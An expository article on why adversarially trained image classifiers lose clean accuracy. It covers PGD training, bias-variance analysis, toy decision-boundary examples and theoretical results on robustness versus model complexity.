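# Why adversarially trained models generalise poorly: the complex-boundary explanation and its limits

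## Adversarial training and the accuracy it costs

Adversarial training helps image classifiers withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. Before each training step, an attack algorithm slightly alters the training pictures in whatever way most damages the classifier's answers, and the classifier trains on the altered pictures instead of the originals. A network trained this way makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than the same network trained normally, although both can fit their training pictures almost perfectly.

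Researchers disagree about why adversarially trained models generalise poorly. One common explanation is that the boundary between classes has to bend around every training image to withstand attacks, and such a contorted boundary does badly on new images. The main rival explanation is nearly the opposite, that adversarial training smooths and constrains the network until it misses distinctions that matter. To test either explanation, we need to define some terms and be careful about which error we are measuring.

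### Classifiers, boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Much of this literature uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be represented as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A neural network turns that list into ten class probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

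The network's answer depends on its parameters, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts them, one small batch of pictures at a time, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the correct class gets a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The test error is the error rate on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures reserved for testing, and the training error is the error rate on the other 50,000.

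Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. If each input had only two numbers, the boundary would be a curve on a sheet of paper.

An adversarial example is a point very close to a correctly classified photograph, usually so close that a person sees no difference, but on the wrong side of the boundary. The size of the change can be measured by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or by its ℓ2 norm, which is its ordinary straight-line length. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The standard setting on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. All 3,072 values may then change at the same time, each by up to 8 brightness steps in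 either direction, so the permitted inputs fill a cube around the photograph.

Clean error is the error rate on unaltered pictures, and robust error is the error rate under an attack of a stated radius (accuracy is 100% minus the error). For normally trained networks, the two are almost unrelated. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the normally trained reference network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

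### The objective and the attack inside it

Normal training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training pictures as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

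Here $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. For each picture, adversarial training finds the permitted change $\delta_i$ that makes the loss largest. It then chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses over the training set.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. For one picture it goes like this:

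1. Pick a random starting change, with every value somewhere between −ε and ε.
2. Add the change to the picture, run the network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight shift would raise the loss, and how steeply.
3. Throw away the steepness and keep the direction. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
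4. Where a value has now moved further than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and pass the altered picture on to training.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8. Suppose the random start brightens one colour value by 3 and the gradient points upward every time. The change goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts to 8, where it stays. A change that starts at −5 needs all seven steps to reach the limit.

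The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each input value separately, so moving one value less doesn't let another move further. An attack can therefore use only the sign of each value's gradient and ignore its size. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found this too weak for training when ε is large, because the network fits the narrow set of images that the one-step attack produces and has no resistance to PGD.

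Once the attack has finished, the outer minimisation is an ordinary training step on the altered picture. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, partly justifies this step because, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions fail here, since their networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. To check empirically whether the approximation was good enough, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This suggests that a much worse point is hard to find by following gradients, but it does not show that none exists. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower.

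### Three different complaints about generalisation

A model generalises well if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training inputs. People who write that adversarially trained networks generalise poorly may mean any of three facts.

An adversarially trained network makes more errors on unaltered pictures than a normally trained network of the same design. The complex-boundary explanation has to account for this difference, which is the main subject here.

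It may look odd to call this a failure of generalisation at all, since adversarial training simply sets a harder task. But Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, got the robust training error on CIFAR-10 down to nearly zero. "No change" is one of the changes open to the attacker, so a network that answers correctly under every permitted change also answers correctly on the untouched training picture. Both networks then have almost no error on the training set, and the whole difference between them shows up on new pictures. The clean test error still grew as Yu and colleagues raised ε. (At a large enough radius the network can no longer fit even its training set, and beyond that point some of the damage is plain failure to fit.)

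The **robust generalisation gap** is the difference between a network's robust error (its error under attack) on the training pictures and on the test pictures. The gap can be very wide, and it would be a problem even if clean accuracy were perfect.

**Robust overfitting** is a rise in robust test error as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) at radius 8/255, and cut the size of the parameter updates by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. In normal training, going on for longer seldom does harm. Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that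 performed best on images held out from training.

Robust overfitting does not explain the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust error rose by 8.2 points between its lowest point and the end of training, but clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so stopping early makes the loss of clean accuracy slightly larger. However, with ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, Rice and colleagues saw clean error rise from 37.5% to 39.9% over the same period. It rose by more on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, though those runs were noisy. Robust overfitting also depends on the attack radius. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found it much milder at 2/255 than at 8/255. They suggest that late in training the network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels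 of cars and trucks, because those features raise the score of the wrong class along with that of the right one.

The literature uses these terms loosely. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies "robust overfitting" to a network with almost no robust training error but poor robust test results. This is the robust generalisation gap, and it involves no late rise in robust test error. Yu and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the gap between a good fit to the training set and a poor clean test error.

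### How much accuracy goes

Early figures come from Mądry and colleagues, whose wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with normal training. After adversarial training at radius 8/255, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The error rate on unaltered images therefore rose from 4.8% to 12.7%, a factor of more than two and a half.

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, which makes them easier to compare with one another. In April 2026 the leaderboard for this radius included these networks:

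| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained reference | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The result in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was still the highest on the leaderboard in 2026. MeanSparse, another 2024 entry, initially seemed to beat it with 75.28% robust accuracy, but a stronger attack reduced that figure to 73.10%.

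The gap of about one percentage point between the first and last rows understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the robust network is far larger than the reference network. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained it with 300 million synthetic pictures from an image generator, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A fair estimate of the loss requires comparing the robust network with a similar one trained without adversarial training.

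*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the board at this radius, none of them newer than 2024, with that of normally trained networks. On average, the robust models scored 7.6 points below a normally trained network with the same or a similar architecture, and 12.0 points below the best normally trained model on record, which reaches 99.5%. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below that record and means an error rate of 6.35% compared with 0.5%.

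The matched figure is rough because Bunzel took the normal accuracies from published papers and code repositories, without retraining any models, and had to substitute a related architecture for more than half of them. Among the 41 exact matches, the accuracy loss is 7.9 points, so the substitutions do not seem to explain the result. About a quarter of the robust models were also trained on additional data, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it would if both groups had equal data.

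Two leaderboard entries exceed 95% clean accuracy, both by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%, several points below the leader's.

The robust accuracies also have a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong to three members of their own team and the language model GPT-4, who judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like another class. If people get right every picture that the network got right, they would average about 90% on the whole attacked test set. Three people are a very small sample, but the result suggests that neither people nor networks can recover part of the missing robust accuracy. This limit doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy, because ordinary networks reach 99.5%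 on the same photographs before the attack.

### Risk, bias and variance

A training method may produce networks that all make the same mistakes (bias) or networks whose mistakes depend on which pictures were in the training set (variance). A raw error rate combines the two, but the bias-variance decomposition measures them separately.

Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training one network on each. Write $f_T(x)$ for the probabilities that the network trained on set $T$ gives for a test picture $x$, and $\bar f(x)$ for the average of those probabilities over all the training sets. Write the label $y$ as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others. Risk is the expected loss on new inputs, and when the loss is squared error it splits exactly in two:

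$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f_T(x)\|^2}_{\text{risk}}\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The error $y-f_T$ equals $(y-\bar f)+(\bar f-f_T)$. When this sum is squared, the cross term contains $\bar f-f_T$, which averages to zero over training sets by the definition of $\bar f$, so only the two squares remain. Yu and colleagues call the first of these the bias, though many textbooks call it the squared bias and use "bias" for the unsquared difference. Because $y$ is the label as recorded, mislabelled and ambiguous pictures add to the bias too.

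For a single test picture, three networks might give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The target for that class is 1, and the average prediction is 0.5.

- The squared bias is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.
- The variance is the average of 0.4², 0² and 0.4², about 0.107.
- The mean squared error, computed directly, is the average of 0.1², 0.5² and 0.9², about 0.357, which is the sum of the other two.

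If three networks all give 0.5 instead, the squared bias is still 0.25 but the variance is zero, so the mean squared error is 0.25. Averaging the predictions of the first three networks would also reduce their error to 0.25, but further averaging would not lower it.

The dispute over boundaries can be tested by comparing networks adversarially trained on different training sets. If adversarial training makes the boundary jagged, bending it around particular training pictures, the bends should change with the training set, and the extra error should be mostly variance. If it over-constrains the network instead, the networks should make much the same mistakes whichever set they were trained on, and the extra error should be mostly bias.

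Under the definition above, bias depends on the training set size as well as on the model and the training method, because the average runs over training sets of one fixed size. The textbook example of bias suggests instead that it is a limit of the model class, the set of functions the model could represent. In that example, a straight line is fitted to curved data, and the error remains however many points one collects, because no straight line can follow the curve.

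A hypothetical example shows how much the size of the training set can affect bias. Suppose one unusual kind of frog photograph appears once in every 100,000 pictures. A network gives it the correct label with probability 1 if its training set contained at least one such picture, and with probability 0 otherwise. About 22% of training sets of 25,000 pictures contain one, so the average prediction is 0.22, the squared bias is about 0.61, and the variance is about 0.17. With training sets of 500,000 pictures, more than 99% contain one and the bias is close to zero, even though the network and the training method are the same.

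Yu and colleagues estimate bias and variance by splitting the training set into two halves and training on each, so for CIFAR-10 the relevant training set size is 25,000. They report that the extra error on images is mostly bias. This could be because the network is too limited to be both robust and accurate, but having too few training images could produce the same measurement.

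## The case for a more complex boundary: squares around points in the plane

The complex-boundary explanation is usually illustrated with a drawing of two classes of points in the plane, each point at the centre of a small square. The square has sides of length 2ε and is the two-dimensional version of the ℓ∞ cube around a photograph. Normal training only has to put the points on the correct side of the decision boundary, but adversarial training also has to keep the boundary out of the squares. Where squares of opposite classes are close together, the boundary has to wind between them.

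### The published drawings

Mądry and colleagues drew this in three panels. In the first, a straight line separates the points. The second adds a square around each point, and the same line cuts through some of the squares. Red stars mark the adversarial examples on the wrong side of the line. In the third, a winding boundary passes between all the squares. In the caption, they describe this boundary as "significantly more complicated" than the line, but they do not define "complicated". They call the figure a conceptual illustration, and it does not show a boundary that a network learned.

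Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, trained a network on points in the plane. A PGD attack can't guarantee robustness, so they calculate a region that is certain to contain every internal state the network could reach under the permitted changes, and train against the worst case in that region. If the network classifies that worst case correctly, no permitted change to the training point can alter its answer. Their plane example has squares with ε = 0.08 and a network with four hidden layers of 100 units. Normal training gives a boundary that cuts through some of the squares, and their method gives one that avoids them all. They state that the example involves no generalisation, so it shows only that a network can fit the squares.

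The third drawing illustrates TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows the boundary from normal training beside the one from TRADES. Both classify every clean training point correctly, but the TRADES boundary has lower robust training error. Zhang and colleagues explain this in terms of distance to the boundary. They split robust error into clean error and "boundary error", the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the network's output on a picture differs from its output on the attacked version. According to Zhang and colleagues, this penalty makes the output smoother and pushes the boundary away from the data.

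That account doesn't need a more complex boundary, and two of their theoretical results suggest a simpler one. In the first, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but every input is within ε of a stripe's edge, so an attacker can flip every answer and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary but is more robust, with clean and robust errors both at 50%.

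The second result concerns inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in many dimensions, and classifiers that put half of the inputs on each side of the boundary. When ε is very small, no such classifier has fewer inputs near its boundary than one with a flat boundary, roughly because a winding boundary has more surface for inputs to be close to. The theorem ignores the labels, which may require a winding boundary. But because winding reduces robustness, a boundary should wind only where the labels require it.

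Zhang and colleagues also measured how pushing the boundary away from the data affects accuracy on real images. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255, and raised the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 5. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the same increase in weight at ε = 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. They think the drop was probably smaller because MNIST is the easier task. The drawing with the squares would also fit this explanation, since a boundary needs little bending when the classes are far apart compared with the size of the squares.

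### Three points and one bend

An example with three points shows when the decision boundary has to bend. Class A has points at (0,0) and (4,0), and class B has one point at (2,1).

The tops of the two A squares are at height ε and the bottom of the B square is at height 1 − ε. While ε is below 0.5, the horizontal line y = 0.5 separates them. Once ε reaches 0.5, the B square extends down to the level of the A squares on either side. Any straight line with both A squares on one side also has everything directly between them on that side, including the bottom of the B square, so no straight line can separate the classes.

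The squares are still well apart. The left A square ends at x = ε and the B square begins at x = 2 − ε, so they meet only when ε = 1. For any radius from 0.5 up to 1, a robust boundary exists but has to bend.

At ε = 0.75 the squares have these corners (bottom left and top right):

- left A square: (−0.75, −0.75) and (0.75, 0.75)
- B square: (1.25, 0.25) and (2.75, 1.75)
- right A square: (3.25, −0.75) and (4.75, 0.75)

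The lowest part of the B square, from height 0.25 to height 0.75, lies between the A squares with a gap of 0.5 on each side. A V-shaped boundary fits through both gaps. Its left arm is the line y = 2.5 − 2x, its right arm is y = 2x − 5.5, and they meet at (2, −1.5), well below the squares. Everything inside the V is class B and everything outside is class A. The straight line y = 0.8 also classifies all three points correctly, so its clean training error is zero, and it protects both A squares. However, it cuts through the B square, which leaves the B point open to attack.

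The V also has to get sharper as the radius grows. Its left arm must pass above the corner of the A square at (ε, ε) and below the corner of the B square at (2 − ε, 1 − ε). Between these corners it has to drop by more than 2ε − 1 over a horizontal distance of 2 − 2ε, so its slope must be steeper than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon-1}{2-2\varepsilon}.$$

The slope is 1 at ε = 0.75, 4 at ε = 0.9 and 9 at ε = 0.95, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 1.

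Whether the boundary keeps getting "more complex" therefore depends on the measure. If we count flat pieces, the boundary goes from one piece to two at ε = 0.5 and never needs a third. If we measure how sharply it turns, its complexity keeps rising until the squares touch. (Under the ℓ2 norm the squares become circles. The straight line still fails at 0.5, but the circles stay apart until ε is about 1.12.)

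### Network size as evidence

Mądry and colleagues drew a testable prediction from their picture. If the robust boundary is more complicated, a network needs more capacity to represent it, meaning it must be able to express a wider range of functions. A small network might therefore succeed at normal training but fail at adversarial training.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network that had two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in the image, followed by a layer of 64 units. The convolutional layers had 2 and 4 pattern detectors. They then repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each size separately in the normal way, against the one-step attack, and against PGD at ε = 0.3. The smallest networks learned the digits well under normal training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Mądry and colleagues conclude that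 a small network has to sacrifice performance on clean images to get any robustness at all. A constant answer is robust because an attacker can't change it, as in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide, at radius 8/255. Mądry and colleagues report these results, where the training loss is the loss on whichever pictures the network trained on, altered or not:

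| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Simple | 92.7% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Normal | Wide | 95.2% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| One-step attack | Simple | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| One-step attack | Wide | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The training losses are the most informative column. Under normal training, both networks fit the data almost perfectly. Under PGD training, the simple network's loss is 1.11, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.33 for the correct class, while the wide network's loss is 0.0218, or a probability of about 0.98. So the simple network has ample capacity to fit the photographs but far too little to fit the cubes around them, while the wide network has enough for both.

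This is good evidence that fitting the cubes is harder than fitting the points, but weaker evidence about the boundaries' shape, because nobody looked at the boundaries. Mądry and colleagues infer a complicated boundary from the need for a large network, but a function could need a large network for other reasons. For example, it might have to ignore many small changes at once, even if its boundary isn't especially crooked. The CIFAR-10 experiments also used only two sizes of network, which is too few to show how much capacity is enough.

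The accuracy figures fit less well with the idea that a contorted boundary causes mistakes on new pictures. Adversarial training lowers the simple network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points and the wide network's by 7.9, leaving clean errors of 20.6% and 12.7%. If contortion caused the mistakes, one might expect the wide network to make more of them, because it is better able to contort its boundary.

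In defence of the explanation, it seems fair to say that many of the simple network's errors are failures to fit, which would hide any harm from bends in the boundary. The bends would then have to account for the 7.9 points that the wide network still loses, although it fits its attacked training pictures almost perfectly. They would also have to account for why a far better fit to the training set raised accuracy on attacked test pictures by only 2.1 points.

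### From bends to variance

All three drawings concern training points. To explain errors on new pictures, the argument must also establish that jagged boundaries lead to higher variance, which is true only if the bends change with the training set.

Yu and colleagues, who criticise the explanation, state this step most clearly. They list all three papers among the sources of a common "mental picture" of adversarial training, then make the inference to variance explicit. Their own drawing shows two networks trained on two random samples from the same simple two-class problem. The two boundaries avoid almost all the squares but look very different from each other. Yu and colleagues then argue that this low-dimensional picture is a poor guide to image classifiers.

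To illustrate this step with the three-point example, suppose that the true boundary is the line y = 0.5, with class B above it and class A below. The original sample fits this rule. So does a second sample with one A point at (2,0) and two B points at (0,1) and (4,1), which is the first sample turned upside down. Normal training could learn this line from either sample and classify every new point correctly.

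At ε = 0.75, the first sample leads to the V described above, and the second leads to an upside-down V with its peak at (2, 2.5) and class A everywhere underneath. The first boundary puts a new class A point at (2, 0.2) in class B, because the point lies inside the V, while the second boundary classifies it correctly. The reverse happens at (0, 0.2), which is also in class A. Neither network made a training error, even under attack. Below ε = 0.5, the same straight line would have worked for both samples, so the disagreement appears only at the larger radius.

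However, the two samples require different boundaries only because the radius, ε = 0.75, is too large for the task. The points (2,0) and (2,1) belong to different classes and are only 1 apart, so their squares overlap. Each sample happens to contain just one of them. If a single sample contained both, no boundary could avoid all the squares.

When every possible A point is more than 2ε from every possible B point, at least one boundary avoids the squares in every possible sample. That boundary may be more crooked than the one normal training finds, but it need not change from sample to sample. Real images may well be in this situation. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work finding that image classes are well separated in the space of pixel values. If that holds at the radii used in training, variance has to come from how the network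 fills the space between its training points, because the squares alone can't produce it.

Larger squares might even reduce that freedom, because each square sets the correct class for a whole region instead of one point. In the three-point example, the boundary must pass through gaps 2 − 2ε wide. These narrow as ε grows, which leaves fewer possible boundaries. The drawing alone doesn't show whether the sharper bends or the narrower gaps affect variance more.

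A related version of the argument concerns the amount of data needed. Sanyal and colleagues accept the first half of the explanation, reporting that adversarial training does produce more complex decision boundaries. They also credit earlier work, including that of Mądry and colleagues, with the idea that learning such boundaries may take more data. That is close to the claim about variance, since collecting more data is the usual way to reduce variance. But where Mądry and colleagues discuss the complicated boundary, they call for a larger network.

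Sanyal and colleagues also have doubts about the word "complex", and one of their drawings shows why. It places small discs on the points of a grid, with one class at (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and so on, and the other at (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and so on. The diagonal line y = x + 0.5 separates the classes, but under the ℓ∞ norm it passes within 0.25 of every centre. The boundary of a chessboard pattern, with each grid point in the middle of its own cell, stays 0.5 away from every centre. The chessboard looks far more complex than the line, but is slightly less complex by a standard statistical measure.

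The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A family with a low VC dimension needs relatively few examples to generalise. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of three, and Sanyal and colleagues find that the family containing the chessboard rule has a VC dimension of two. The rule is easy to state (round both coordinates to the nearest whole number, add them, and check whether the sum is odd), so a learner with the right representation gets all the bends in the boundary at once. A learner that has to discover each bend separately from nearby training points would need much more data. The argument that a boundary with many bends leads to poor generalisation assumes that neural networks learn in this second way. That is plausible for a network trained on a few dozen points in the plane, but much less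 obvious for one trained on 50,000 photographs.

Despite these gaps, the explanation predicts that variance should make up most of the extra clean error, and that it should rise as ε grows, because larger squares require sharper bends. For variance to dominate, the mistakes must differ from one training set to another. Suppose that a fraction p of possible training sets lead to a confident wrong answer on a test picture, and the rest to a confident right one. For the correct class, the squared bias at that picture is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.09 whether one training set in ten goes wrong or nine in ten do, but the squared bias is 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. Variance is the larger part only when p is below one half, so most of the extra mistakes would have to be ones that a network trained on a different sample would probably avoid. Averaging the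 predictions of several adversarially trained networks, each trained on its own sample, should then recover much of the lost accuracy.

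## The case from theory: tasks where only a complex classifier is robust

The drawings in the plane involve only training points. Theorists have made the argument more precise by constructing whole classification tasks, which also cover new inputs. In these tasks a simple classifier can be accurate, but every simple classifier fails under attack, while a more complex one succeeds. These examples show that too little complexity can reduce accuracy, but not that photographs resemble the constructed tasks. This version of the explanation also predicts a different kind of error from the one the drawings predict.

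### A vote among weak clues

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task that needs little more than addition. A coin toss decides the class y, which is +1 or −1. The input is a list of n numbers, each of which independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, so each is a very weak clue to y. The attacker may change each number by up to ε = 0.5.

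A simple classifier here means a linear one. It multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total, so its decision boundary is a single flat surface.

The obvious linear classifier gives all the numbers equal weight. On average, each number contributes 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 towards the correct answer. With n = 40,000, the total averages 800 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 200, so the classifier is wrong only about 0.003% of the time. Shifting every number by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 raises the error rate to only about 0.006%, because the shifts largely cancel.

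An attacker makes the shifts add up instead. Moving all 40,000 numbers by 0.5 away from the correct class changes the total by 20,000, far more than the 800.

Other weights don't help. For weights $w_i$, the best attack shifts every number against the sign of its weight, so the classifier survives only if

$$y\sum_i w_i x_i \;>\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The left side averages at most 0.02 times the sum of the $|w_i|$, which is 25 times too small when ε is 0.5. Nakkiran bounds the chance that luck makes up the difference. At this radius, the bound gives every linear classifier a robust error of at least about 11%, however large n is. (Nakkiran prints the average contribution as 0.01 instead of 0.02, but this affects the theorem only for radii between those two values.)

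Linear classifiers also face a trade-off. Suppose a classifier adds up only k of the numbers, with equal weights. It withstands the attack only when more than three quarters of those k numbers match the correct class, which gives these error rates:

| Numbers used | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| 40,000 | 0.003% | almost 100% |

Nakkiran proves that, for all votes of this kind, the clean error raised to the power γ, plus the robust error, is at least 1, where γ is a positive constant that depends only on the radius. The robust error must therefore approach 100% as the clean error approaches zero.

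The complex classifier rounds each number to +1 or −1 before adding. A shift of 0.5 can't change what a number rounds to, so the error rate is 0.003% with or without the attack. When n is 3, the linear classifier's boundary is one plane, while the complex classifier's boundary is made of six quarter-planes. The number of pieces in the complex boundary grows exponentially with n.

Unlike the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, this one allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and the trade-off exists only among simple classifiers. Nakkiran suggests that real networks may lose accuracy for the same reason: robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to be an example, but current models may be unable to represent them.

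Nakkiran admits that rounding is a modest addition, and a neural network could do it with two hidden units per number. A second construction makes the gap in complexity between normal and robust classifiers exponential. Each input contains n random bits, and its class is g(bits), where g is extremely hard to compute, such as a random table with 2ⁿ entries. The input also contains one extra number, which is ε if the class is 1 and 0 otherwise. A normal classifier only has to read the extra number, but an attacker can erase it, and then the classifier has to compute g. The bits survive a small attack, so a robust classifier exists, but no classifier that runs in less than exponential time does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

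Nakkiran calls the extra number an "easy but fragile" feature. Natural data is unlikely to involve a function as hard as g, but a function that is merely too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a related explanation, that normally trained networks lack robustness because training fits simple features first and neglects complex robust ones.

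### A crooked boundary from a small family

The rounding rule has a boundary with a vast number of pieces but can be written in one line. Sanyal and colleagues prove a similar theorem about their two diagonal rows of discs and the chessboard rule. Inputs fall anywhere inside the discs, which have a radius of about 0.35. The rows are 0.707 apart, so any straight line that separates them must pass through a corridor at most 0.016 wide. An ℓ2 attack of radius just over 0.02 therefore succeeds on at least 0.05% of inputs for any such line. This lower bound grows with the attack radius, reaching about 13% at 0.145. The chessboard rule makes no errors under attacks of either radius.

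The theorem also covers how much data a learner needs. The chessboard family has a lower VC dimension than the family of straight lines, since it contains only the chessboard rule and the same rule with the classes swapped. One correctly labelled point is enough to choose between these two rules, while a learner that fits straight lines needs many points to place the line well.

Mislabelled training data can even make the more flexible family of classifiers less robust than the simpler one. Suppose that inputs cluster in small balls, each belonging to one class, and that some training labels are wrong. With enough data, every ball contains a mislabelled point. If a classifier fits all the labels, an attacker can move any input in a ball to a point that the classifier gets wrong.

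Sanyal and colleagues construct a task on the number line. Each input lies within 1/4 of a whole number, and its class depends on whether an odd number of certain binary digits of that whole number are ones. Rules based on these digits can't fit wrong labels in the training data, and the best such rule has zero clean error and zero robust error at radii below 1/4. Unions of intervals can fit every wrong label by making an exception at each mislabelled point. A union that does this can still have zero clean error, but with enough training data its robust error is at least 10% at any radius. Yet unions of intervals have infinite VC dimension, because they can label any set of points on the line in every possible way.

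Sanyal and colleagues also tested whether networks learn crooked boundaries without adversarial training. They trained three small networks on coloured blobs in the plane. One had two layers of 100 units, one had two layers of 1,000, and one had four layers of 100. They compared these with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, so its boundary runs halfway between neighbouring points of opposite classes. The networks' boundaries were much simpler and much less robust, though the comparison is by eye. Even the wide network learned a simple boundary, so the cause was probably the training method's bias towards simple boundaries rather than a lack of capacity.

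They trained a 50-layer network to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into the dataset's hundred classes, then added up its scores within broader groups of classes. Its robust error was lower, at every radius they tried, than that of the same network trained directly on the broader groups. Neither network was adversarially trained. The more detailed labels may have helped the first network learn a better representation, which would support their view that crooked boundaries result partly from a poor representation.

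### Storing answers and learning a rule

One objection is that large networks already fit the attacked training set. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues fit it almost perfectly, so it seems odd to say that it lacked capacity.

The reply is that fitting the cubes around 50,000 photographs is much easier than being right throughout the cubes around all possible photographs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove bounds on both tasks for networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With N training points in d dimensions, the number of non-zero weights grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

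| What the network must achieve | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| No robust error on N training points | Nd | √(Nd) |
| Low robust test error, classes separable by a flat surface | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Low robust test error, inputs on a k-dimensional surface | exponential in k | exponential in k |

The bounds assume two classes at least 2ε apart. For the training set, they also assume an attack radius below ε/2. The lower bounds on robust test error also require that the distribution doesn't give any region of the possible inputs too little probability. They are worst-case results, meaning that some task of each kind needs a network this large.

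The proof for flat surfaces places an input at every point of a grid with K positions along each of the first d − 1 coordinates. Each input's last coordinate is very slightly above or below the middle of the cube, depending on its class. A flat surface through the middle separates the classes perfectly, and a learner can find a good one from a number of examples proportional to d.

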